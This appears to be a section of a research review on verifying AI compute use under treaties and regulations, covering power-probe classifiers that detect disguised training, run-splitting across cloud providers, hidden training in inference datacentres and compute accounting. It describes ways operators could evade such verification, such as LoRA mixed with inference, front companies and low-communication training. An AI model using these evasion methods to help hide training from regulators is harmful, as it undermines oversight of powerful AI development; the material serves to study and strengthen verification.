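This is fast enough to follow the chip's work, even though its circuits switch more than a billion times a second, because components in the power supply smooth out the fastest changes and the work itself changes much more slowly. Most of the models in the experiment processed eight texts of 512 tokens at once, or 4,096 tokens. If a layer's table W has 4,096 rows and columns, one matrix multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes it in about 0.27 milliseconds,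 so it can complete about 3,600 a second, which is well below 20 kHz.

The update is distinctive because memory limits its speed. If the optimizer is Adam and every number takes up two bytes, the chip reads four numbers for each parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages) and writes back three, for a total of 14 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore requires 112 gigabytes of memory traffic per update, which takes at least 23 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed of about 4.8 × 10¹² bytes a second. During that time the arithmetic units are mostly idle, and the current fluctuates less than it does before and after. In the recordings, the update appears as a quiet interval in every training step.

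### Accuracy on undisguised work

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of undisguised work, each from a separate run with the program freshly loaded. They ran language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, from 17 openly available families, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

| Kind of work | Recordings |
|---|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 170 |
| LoRA | 170 |
| Training with gradient accumulation | 170 |
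| Inference | 170 |
| Non-AI work | 250 |
| Total | 930 |

In gradient accumulation, the chip processes several batches before each update. All three kinds of training count as one class, so a classifier that labeled every case "training" would be right in 510 of 930 cases, or 54.8%. The forest reached 97% on model families not in its training data.

More than half the recordings show training, so Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score that gives the three classes equal weight. For each class they calculate F1, which combines precision (P) with the detection rate (R):

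F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average over training, inference and non-AI work was 0.955, where 1 is perfect. The classifier's accuracy therefore did not depend on the large number of recordings of AI training.

It also worked with much less data. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%. That is less than the 44,100 readings a second an audio CD stores for each channel, so a working monitor would not need laboratory electronics.

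A lower rate might also make the probe more acceptable to operators. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical traces of computation to recover a neural network's structure and parameters, and even users' text. An operator could reasonably fear that a foreign inspector's probe would do the same. Recordings made at a lower rate contain less information, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how much of a model's design they still reveal.

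### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four ways of disguising training as inference, with ten recordings of each for every model family, or 680 in all. They tested three versions of the classifier. They trained the first only on undisguised work. For the held-out-strategy test, they trained the second on undisguised work and three of the disguises, then tested it on the fourth. They trained the third on all four disguises and tested it on the same disguises in model families missing from its training data.

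| Class of training | Detection rate, trained on undisguised work only | Detection rate, disguise held out | Detection rate, model family held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parameter update broken up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chip slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
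| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals. Each comes from repeatedly drawing 17 families at random from the 17 tested, allowing repeats, and recording how much the average detection rate varies. The 48–88% range therefore describes uncertainty about the average, and individual models may lie outside it.

LoRA mixed with inference was also the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which detected it 42.6% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the faster probe seems to make such evasion substantially harder. The results are hard to compare, though, because Rahman and Tajdari's evader knew how the classifier worked. The lower end of the new range, 48%, is close to the earlier 42.6%, so most of the evidence for an improvement comes from the added rule.

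### A rule for brief events

The forest uses features calculated over the whole five-second recording, and in this disguise the parameter update takes up only about 1% of that time. Suppose a feature is 1 during inference and 0.2 during an update. Its average would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, almost indistinguishable from pure inference, but its minimum would still be 0.2.

Gargiulo and Kulp's rule uses the minimum. It takes the strength of the current in frames of half a millisecond, smooths the series over 20 milliseconds and compares the lowest point with the typical level:

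depth of dip = 1 − (lowest smoothed value / median value)

Inference gives a depth near 0 because the signal is fairly even. In the recordings of disguised LoRA, the median depth was about 0.68, so the current's fluctuations fell to about a third of their usual strength. An idle chip also causes a deep dip, so the rule requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10 kHz. This is true of most updates, but high-frequency noise dominates when the chip is idle. If a recording passes both tests, the rule changes its label from inference to training.

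Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold using only undisguised recordings, choosing the lowest value at which the rule mislabelled none of the inference or non-AI recordings. This choice guaranteed that the rule added no false alarms on those recordings. They then set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the classifier trained only on undisguised work, 2.5 points for the one with a disguise held out, and 1.4 points for the one with model families held out.

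The detection rate of at least 98% comes with the 2.5-point increase in the false-alarm rate, or about ten more false alarms among the 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work. That increase could be a serious problem in continuous use, because each chip has 17,280 five-second windows a day, and a verifier would have to look for repeated dips before acting.

The 98% also comes from an easier test than a true held-out one. The forest had no examples of disguised LoRA, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch it. The result suggests that a monitor should look for short events as well as calculate averages, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a disguise its designers hadn't studied.

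### What disguise costs the evader

Each disguise slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how many tokens per second the chip used for real training and compared this with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. For the four models whose results they list, the rate was 28.1% to 69.3% lower with the disguise.

An evader can make up for a loss of x by using 1 / (1 − x) times as many chips. The three disguises that train all of a model's parameters lost between 28% and 56%. If the same losses applied to a run that normally needs 60,000 chips, the evader would need between about 83,000 and 137,000 to finish on time, and the hardened classifier would still catch at least 99% of the recordings.

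LoRA mixed with inference lost 34–69% relative to full fine-tuning. The loss is larger for someone who would have used LoRA anyway, because LoRA alone is much faster than full fine-tuning.

*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* questions how much such costs deter disguised training. A company that trains models for profit may decide that a disguised run isn't worth the money, but someone preparing a catastrophic misuse of AI may be willing to pay and to wait. The post suggests that only measures such as chip registries, location checks and remote shutdown may work against them.

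### How far the results apply

All 1,610 recordings came from one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based classifier worked on new GPU models after training on several others, and Gargiulo and Kulp take this as an encouraging sign for the probe. The evidence is only indirect, because each type of card has its own power circuits, which affect the current in the cable. The single GPU also exchanged no gradients with other chips, so the recordings lack the communication pauses of a large training run.

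The most important omission is ordinary chatbot use. In every inference recording, the model processed whole texts at the same batch size as in training and generated no answers. Matching the batch sizes makes the comparison fair and somewhat hard, since large batches make inference resemble training. But a chip generating an answer token by token spends much of its time waiting for memory, as it does during a parameter update. A rule based on quiet, memory-limited moments might therefore raise more false alarms on chatbot use.

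*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a newer set of H200 recordings in which training episodes are hidden in declared serving (inference for users). This is closer to what a verifier would face.

The non-AI workloads were basic operations such as sorting, copying memory and multiplying matrices. A complete weather simulation combines many such operations in a repeating cycle and could be harder to tell from training. Gargiulo and Kulp also shortened the training cycle for three of the larger models so that every training recording contained at least one full parameter update. If updates were further apart, a five-second recording could miss the update, which is the most recognisable part of training, so a verifier would need longer recordings.

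The tests of disguise were also narrow. None combined an unfamiliar disguise with an unfamiliar model, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not repeatedly adapt their disguises to the classifier, whereas Rahman and Tajdari had done so over five rounds. Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with full knowledge of the classifier a disaster scenario, but *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that such knowledge would be normal under a treaty, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector before accepting its verdicts. The post suggests publishing the method while keeping the measurement times secret.

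### Getting a probe into the building

The probe requires access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The coil is cheap. Rahman budgets $150 for one, so coils for 60,000 chips would cost $9 million, about six days' rent for the chips at a dollar per chip-hour. Recording equipment, installation and guards would add to this. Many chips in large clusters also have no separate cable to clamp the coil around, because they are modules that draw power through the board beneath them.

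A verifier might instead check a random sample. If covert training occupies a fraction p of the chips and the verifier tests n of them, the chance that at least one of the tested chips is training is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were in covert use, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. But the operator must not know in advance which chips will be sampled, or it could move the covert work to others. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the 50 tests would produce one or two false flags on average.

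The verifier's equipment needs protection from the operator too. For devices that monitor network traffic, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends guards, tamper-evident cameras and unannounced inspections, possibly by teams from several organisations that watch one another. Inspectors could also set the electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles and record the pattern, which would be hard for an intruder to reproduce. MIRI estimates that parts for its full set of defences would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, but the estimate comes from a three-week study, and no one has built the system.

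A secure probe would make forged telemetry harder to use. If the verifier collected both telemetry and probe data, a replayed recording of inference would have to match the changes in current that the probe measured at the same moment. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining the two sources but did not test this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) predicts that operators will rarely accept a probe on every chip, and instead models a power meter that covers a whole data centre and is outside the operator's control. When many chips train together, they alternate between computing at high power and communicating at low power, about once a second. The model predicts that a meter can detect this rhythm and that hiding it is expensive. However, the meter would also detect some work other than training, because it responds to any load with a similar cycle.

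### Tests when no hardware is trustworthy

The tests by Monfared and colleagues show how busy a chip is without requiring access to the building. They are meant for cases where the operator may have tampered with both the GPU and its host computer. Three of the four tests are timed puzzles. One is a search for an input that produces a rare result. Its time depends on luck, so the verifier needs many rounds. Another is a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before, which gives steadier times. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as a neural network.

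Checking a matrix multiplication takes far less work than performing it. To check a chip's result C for A × B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong result passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2, and all five checks with a probability of at most 1/32. For the matrices in the experiment, with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

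Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the chip while it solved the puzzles and found that larger models delayed the answers more. Frequent puzzles also slowed the models down, which would burden lawful customers.

In the remaining test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that depends on it. When the data was in the host computer's memory instead, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later, a delay large enough to detect over a network. The test takes little power, and the chip can do other work between requests.

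On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, this leaves 20 for everything else. Training with Adam needs at least eight bytes per parameter if each number takes two bytes, so the remaining space could hold a model of at most 2.5 billion parameters, not counting intermediate results. The test thus works partly by limiting what the chip can train, but it limits lawful inference in the same way. With a 72-billion-parameter model running, part of the verifier's data no longer fitted and the answers came late. The method therefore seems better suited to chips that an operator has declared idle than to a busy commercial service.

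Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for the tests or measure their false-alarm rates. They also acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could respond in place of the one under test. An operator with undeclared chips could make this substitution, so the verifier would still need a complete list of the hardware.

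## Training runs divided among cloud accounts and providers

Telemetry and power probes can show that a chip is training a model, but training is usually lawful below a certain size. A cloud customer could therefore train openly and still avoid a duty to report by dividing one large run among several accounts or providers and keeping each part below the limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring. The parts can run at the same time and share their results, or run one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model left by the previous one.

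### The comparison with cash deposits

The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime, even if the customer earned the money honestly. Banks must also add up the cash transactions they know one customer made in a day, and report suspicious patterns below the limit. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly recommends monitoring cloud computing use below the threshold to catch structuring.

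A verifier of AI training has two advantages over a bank regulator. Few customers rent thousands of AI chips, so there are fewer records to search. The parts of a training run must also exchange data or pass on a model, whereas deposits at two banks may be unconnected. But cloud providers have no equivalent of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives reports from all US banks and can compare them.

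### What each provider can see

Besides its billing and traffic records, a provider has the name, payment details and internet addresses that a customer uses, though Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. They consider it fairly easy for a provider to add up one customer's use across all its own data centres. If the customer has accounts in different names, however, the provider must first recognise that they belong to the same customer.

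When a customer rents chips from several providers, nobody else sees the total. One provider may notice regular traffic to a competitor's data centre, but it can't see how many chips the customer rents there or what they are used for.

Suppose that providers must report any run that reaches 10²⁶ operations, and that a customer divides a run of that size equally among five of them. Each part takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. On Heim and colleagues' estimate that the whole run needs 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, the providers would see the following:

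| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Days at each provider | Days for the whole run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undivided run | 60,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Five parts at the same time | 12,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Five parts in turn, at full speed | 60,000 | 18 | 90 |
| Five parts in turn, at a fifth of full speed | 12,000 | 90 | 450 |

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers calculate the rate of computing as well as the total, which would expose a customer who used 60,000 chips for 18 days. An order for 12,000 chips for 90 days is much less revealing, because it might come from a company that serves a popular chatbot or a developer training a smaller model that it has no duty to report.

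### The case that verifiers can detect divided runs

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that the small number of large providers limits this tactic. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the legal limit is just above the size of current models, the developer of a next-generation model would have to divide its run among more than ten providers to stay under it, and few companies can supply computing on that scale.

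The number of parts needed is the size of the run divided by the limit. The argument is therefore strong for a run of 10²⁷ operations under a limit of 10²⁶, which would need ten parts, but weak for a run slightly above the limit, which two providers could handle. A lower limit would force a developer to use more providers, but it would also bring more lawful customers close to it.

Seferis and Fist propose a two-stage method. In the first stage, each provider compares every job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ per job, so that providers can detect the parts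 of a divided run. Each of the five parts in the example would use 20 times that many operations.

The second stage adds up each customer's suspect jobs, including those that ran in succession and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. The customer is due for inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 4,900 H100s, based on Heim and colleagues' figures. Seferis and Fist consider the method successful if evading it takes at least three years, because the resulting model would be out of date by then, though they don't expect to stop a patient developer altogether.

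The paper argues for the method but does not test it on real or simulated cloud records. Some of its assumptions also look optimistic. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, but each provider in a divided run only has to host part of it, and more companies can supply 12,000 chips than 60,000. The paper also suggests using the same rate threshold for single jobs as for a customer's combined jobs. When five equal parts run at once, each has only a fifth of the combined rate, so the threshold for single jobs should be lower.

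They also argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computing, speed or communication that training requires. This is most convincing for the total number of operations. A customer can reduce the speed by taking longer, and researchers have already found ways to train small models with much less communication. Even the total needed for a given level of ability falls over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms divide it by about three each year, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ after two years to cover equally capable models.

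### Linking records without classifying jobs

The method seems to require each provider to classify its own workloads, but its three thresholds measure the size of a job more than its type. A large inference service or weather simulation could exceed all three and be misclassified as training. Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because they expect so few customers of this size that unnecessary inspections would be a small burden. A classifier that reads the chips' counters could prevent many of these false alarms if it worked as well on large clusters as it has on single machines.

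Without classification, a verifier would struggle to tell which jobs belong to the same training run. Suppose that each of the five providers has 40 customers that started a job of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the same quarter. Any five jobs, one from each provider, add up to about 10²⁶ operations, and there are 40⁵, or about 100 million, such combinations. Start dates would narrow the search, but not enough, because about 3,600 combinations would start in the same week by chance if the jobs started evenly over the 13 weeks.

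Customer names are far more useful. Suppose that ten companies each have an account with all five providers, and that the other 150 accounts belong to 150 different companies. Only the first ten companies reach the limit. The verifier can rule out the other 150 without knowing what they were doing because, as Heim and colleagues point out, no single run can be larger than a customer's total use. If one company is hiding a divided run, the verifier has ten companies to investigate instead of 160.

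To choose among those ten, the verifier needs to know what the chips were doing. It could use a classifier, question the companies or ask them for evidence. Linking records without classification therefore works for screening, but it can't prove that anyone trained a model.

Adding up a customer's cloud use works less well for slow runs. Five parts run in turn, on 12,000 chips each, take 450 days, so the verifier has to add up at least 450 days of use. A lawful customer that keeps 12,000 chips equally busy with inference for that long also reaches 10²⁶ operations, at a single provider. The longer the period, the more lawful customers the verifier has to investigate and the more it depends on classification. Cloud records also omit chips that the customer owns, so a company could do part of the run in its own data centre without adding to its total.

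The most serious weakness is that a customer can use false identities. If the covert customer rented through five front companies, all five would be among the 150 that the verifier had ruled out.

### Network traffic between the parts

Traffic between providers may reveal that accounts under different names are connected. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange of gradients is about a terabyte (10¹² bytes). If the sites exchanged gradients at every update and made a million updates in 90 days, each site would have to send roughly 130 gigabytes a second, far more than almost any other customer would send to an outside network.

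Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that trained language models with about 500 times less communication. In the example, that would reduce the traffic to one terabyte about every 65 minutes, or two petabytes over the whole run. They argue that providers would still notice the traffic because a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world and the transfers would come at regular intervals. The regularity seems the better clue, since companies that store video or keep backups also move petabytes between sites, although they sometimes do so on a fixed schedule too.

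The experiments used four servers with eight H100s each and models of at most a billion parameters, so they don't show that the technique works for a leading model. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers could train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end. That ability would also help a state train a model across many small hidden sites.

When the parts run one after another, the customer has to move the model only four times, so traffic is a poor clue. The verifier depends mainly on identity and long-term totals.

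### Lawful customers with many accounts

Companies often use several clouds for ordinary reasons. They may buy from whichever provider is cheapest or has chips available, or keep a second copy of a service running in case the first fails. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has partnerships with both Amazon and Google. Keeping two copies of a service up to date also involves sending data between providers at regular intervals, much as a divided training run does.

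Resellers cause both false alarms and missed detections. A reseller rents chips in bulk from a provider and sublets them to its own customers, so the provider may record hundreds of small customers as one very large one. The reseller may then reach the limit even though none of its customers has trained a large model. A covert customer that rents through several resellers doesn't appear in the providers' records.

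Universities and research institutes may have a separate account for each laboratory or grant. Combining the accounts' computing use could make many small projects look like one large training run. Treating each account as a separate customer avoids this, but would also let a developer hide a large run by dividing it among its own departments.

The number of false alarms depends on how common these arrangements are among customers with thousands of chips, but neither Heim and colleagues nor Seferis and Fist estimate this.

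### Confidentiality and coarse records

Customers have reason to object to providers sharing their records. Several large cloud providers also develop AI models, so they could learn about a rival's plans from its orders. Heim and colleagues warn that exchanging this information could also raise problems under competition law. Providers could avoid some of these problems by reporting to a regulator instead of each other.

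Supporters reply that the regulator can calculate a customer's total from the number and type of chips and the hours of use, which providers already record for billing, without seeing code, training data or users' messages. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. To link the records, every provider would have to use the same identifier for a customer, so someone would still have to check who the customer is. The identifiers might also give limited protection, since anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which company rented 12,000 chips.

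The coarse records are enough to rule out most customers, as the example shows. The regulator would need more intrusive evidence only for the few whose totals reach the limit. But those few are likely to be the leading AI companies, which have the most valuable secrets.

European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if US providers must report on European customers. They suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government could then share some of the information with the United States.

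### Customer-identification rules

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services. Providers would have had to report foreign customers' training of large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, but only if they had "knowledge" of it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that such training was happening. A provider hosting only one part of a well-divided training run might not have had that awareness.

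The department does not appear to have adopted the proposal, which rested partly on the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. An earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021, still provides a basis for the identity checks. The rule would not have covered American customers, so a US developer could have divided a run without appearing in the reports.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It addresses a practice described in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in which Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to rent them in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a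 US arms embargo. This measure of computing power multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, a sixteenth of the 12,000 that each provider supplies in the example.

Parts of the rule address the weaknesses of linked records. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule adds up computing power across linked data centres and covers customers that train models on behalf of restricted companies. A data centre's refusal to provide information about its customers counts against it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and operators that they may need to identify their customers' customers, which would make it harder to hide behind a reseller.

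But the sum covers sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole", and may not include separate rentals from unrelated providers. The rule is an export control, so it doesn't limit training or apply to a US or European developer that divides a run for its own use. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency responsible previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and supported a bill to extend its authority.

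## Training hidden in data centres declared for inference

Cloud billing records don't cover a developer that trains on its own chips. Suppose such a developer owns a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip). Inspectors have visited the site and counted the chips, and the owner says the site only serves finished models to users. The verifier knows where the chips are, but not whether any are training a model.

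A verifier could start by looking for the signature of training in the building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested a detector in simulations and found that it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest facility would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. When the detector combined a whole day's readings, the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1% per day, and it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise tested. But large-batch inference can have the same regular cycle that the detector relies on, and the simulations did not cover training that lacks this cycle.

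### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning has long stretches without this cycle, when the model generates the attempts it will be trained on. It produces them one token at a time, just as it does when answering a chatbot user.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the chips train on everything they generate. Its share of the time is larger because it uses the chips less efficiently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check inference by repeating it, reports that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. With a factor of four, generation takes eight units of time for every six spent on training, or 57% of the total. If the developer discards nine-tenths of the generated attempts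 as uninformative, generation's share rises to 93%.

A classifier that labels these chips "inference" is correct, but the label still misleads the verifier. The attempts differ from ordinary service in which model produces them and what happens to the text afterwards, and the verifier can't see either from a chip's power use or counters. The absence of users is weak evidence of training, since lawful large-batch inference has no users either.

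### Limits on communication between servers

Some proposals would make training impractical in a declared facility by restricting the traffic between its servers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, considers replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with connections limited to 100 kilobytes a second. Inference could continue because text needs little bandwidth. The essay estimates that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month on about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. At that rate, a rack of 100 H100-equivalents would process roughly 6,000 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes of text, a second.

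Ordinary training across many racks would be very slow, because a 10-gigabyte set of gradients would take 28 hours to send and a thousand updates would take more than three years. Reinforcement learning is less affected, because the chips that generate attempts mostly send out text, which the limit has to allow. The parameter updates need far fewer chips and could take place at an undeclared site. A tight limit would delay the regular copies of the updated model that the generating chips need, but the essay concludes that traffic limits alone might hardly slow this kind of training.

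It argues that the verifier would need at least one of three stronger measures:

- accounting for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory;
- clearing the servers' memory every few minutes, so that an undeclared model can't remain there;
- checking outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry anything else.

The 95% figure is based on the assumption that about 5% of a developer's chips might be in hidden sites anyway, so a smaller unexplained share in declared sites would add little. Clearing memory is demanding because a one-gigabyte model takes up only about 0.005% of the memory in a modern rack. The essay puts the uncertainty of current output-check prototypes at about 1%, which is a hundred times too high. It originally called the feasibility of all three an open question, but a later note says that output checks and memory accounting are probably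 workable at short notice.

### How compute accounting works

Both of those measures are parts of compute accounting, an idea that goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in their memory. An operator would have to explain each snapshot with a transcript of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips and rerun parts of the transcripts.

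The proposal depends on trustworthy logging inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to large-scale inference and describes a version for existing chips that relies on external sensors and separate computers.

1. The operator declares which models it ran, on which chips and when, and keeps the inputs, outputs and settings needed to repeat the work.
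2. It gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The operator therefore can't rewrite a record later, and the verifier can't read the record from its hash.
3. The verifier chooses some of the records at random, after the operator has committed to all of them.
4. The operator loads the chosen records and the declared model into a trusted cluster, a small group of secured computers with no outside connection. The cluster checks the records against their hashes and repeats the computation.
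5. The cluster compares the new results with the recorded ones and reports whether they match.
6. The verifier estimates how much chip time all the declared work required and compares it with the facility's capacity.

Repeating the work tests whether the records are true, but only the comparison with total capacity can reveal work that the operator never recorded.

The verifier also needs to be sure that the records describe what passed through the facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that tap every data cable between the cluster and the outside world and calculate the hashes themselves. The operator would then have to produce the original data behind any hash the verifier picks, including data it would have preferred to leave out.

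### How many records to check

The formula for testing a random sample of chips also applies to records. If a share f of the logged work is false and a rerun exposes any false record, s independent samples are all true with probability (1 − f)ˢ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

If 1% of the logged work is false, a verifier who checks 300 samples has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false case. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length of the log, so 300 are enough for a thousand chips or a million. If only 0.1% of the work is false, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

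The verifier must sample records in proportion to the chip time they account for, so that a ten-chip-hour record is ten times as likely to be chosen as a one-chip-hour record. If every record had the same chance of selection, an operator could put its false claims into a few very large records. Reruns may also miss some false records. If they expose only half, f in the formula becomes f/2, and the verifier needs about 600 samples instead of 300.

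Shavit applied similar reasoning to chips. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed, or 4% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. Inspecting one chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of revealing the run, and 60 inspections a year would find it with 90% probability. Shavit also estimated that finding any run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million more powerful chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

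### When honest reruns differ

A verifier that required exact matches would accuse many honest operators, because repeating a computation on a GPU often gives a slightly different result. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many users' requests the chip is processing together. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large language model gave 80 different answers when it ran the same prompt 1,000 times with its random choices switched off.

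DiFR measures how large the difference is. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the verifier has the seed, it can reproduce the noise and work out which token the model should have chosen. For each token, the method calculates:

gap = highest noisy score in the rerun − noisy score of the recorded token

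The gap is zero when the tokens match. If the recorded token scores 6.20 in the rerun and another scores 6.21, rounding could easily have changed the choice, but it is an unlikely explanation if the other scores 9. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on approved hardware.

In the experiments, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. A smaller deviation, such as a slight increase in the randomness setting, was harder to detect in one model when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the honest results then varied more.

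Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed models, sampling errors and simulated software faults, all typical of a careless or cost-cutting provider. A model that differs from the declared one only by a few rounds of reinforcement learning might produce smaller gaps, and the verifier would then need more tokens to detect it. The shared seed prevents one simple kind of false record because it leaves only one acceptable value for nearly every token. Some other methods check only that a text is consistent with the model's internal calculations, so an operator could write any text and calculate matching evidence for it.

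Even a low error rate can make a false mismatch likely when many samples are tested. If one honest record in 1,000 fails the test, a set of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one false mismatch. At one in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%. Exact comparison is possible when both sides use the same hardware and software that always adds numbers in the same order, but Karvonen and colleagues expect most real services to be too varied for this.

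A mismatch also doesn't reveal its cause. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design published on GreaterWrong, warns that a cheater could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then, if necessary, moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

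Training is harder to check than inference. The verifier can rerun short segments of the training run between saved copies of the model and test whether the result is close enough to the next copy, but researchers have found ways to fool early versions of this test. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance, which makes a false transcript harder to construct. He notes that it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model creates much of the data during the run. A facility restricted to inference avoids this problem, because the verifier should be able to rerun every declared job as inference.

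### Whether the work explains the capacity

The example facility has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose that the verifier's account looks like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declared inference, estimated from reruns | 54.00 | 75% |
| Declared testing and maintenance | 3.60 | 5% |
| Idle time, confirmed by measurement | 12.96 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 1.44 | 2% |
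| Total | 72.00 | 100% |

The unexplained 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running continuously. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 145 days but would need about four years to reach 10²⁶. The same 2% is therefore a serious gap under a law that uses the lower threshold, but a small one under a law that uses the higher. It also matters more in a larger fleet, since 2% of a million chips is 20,000.

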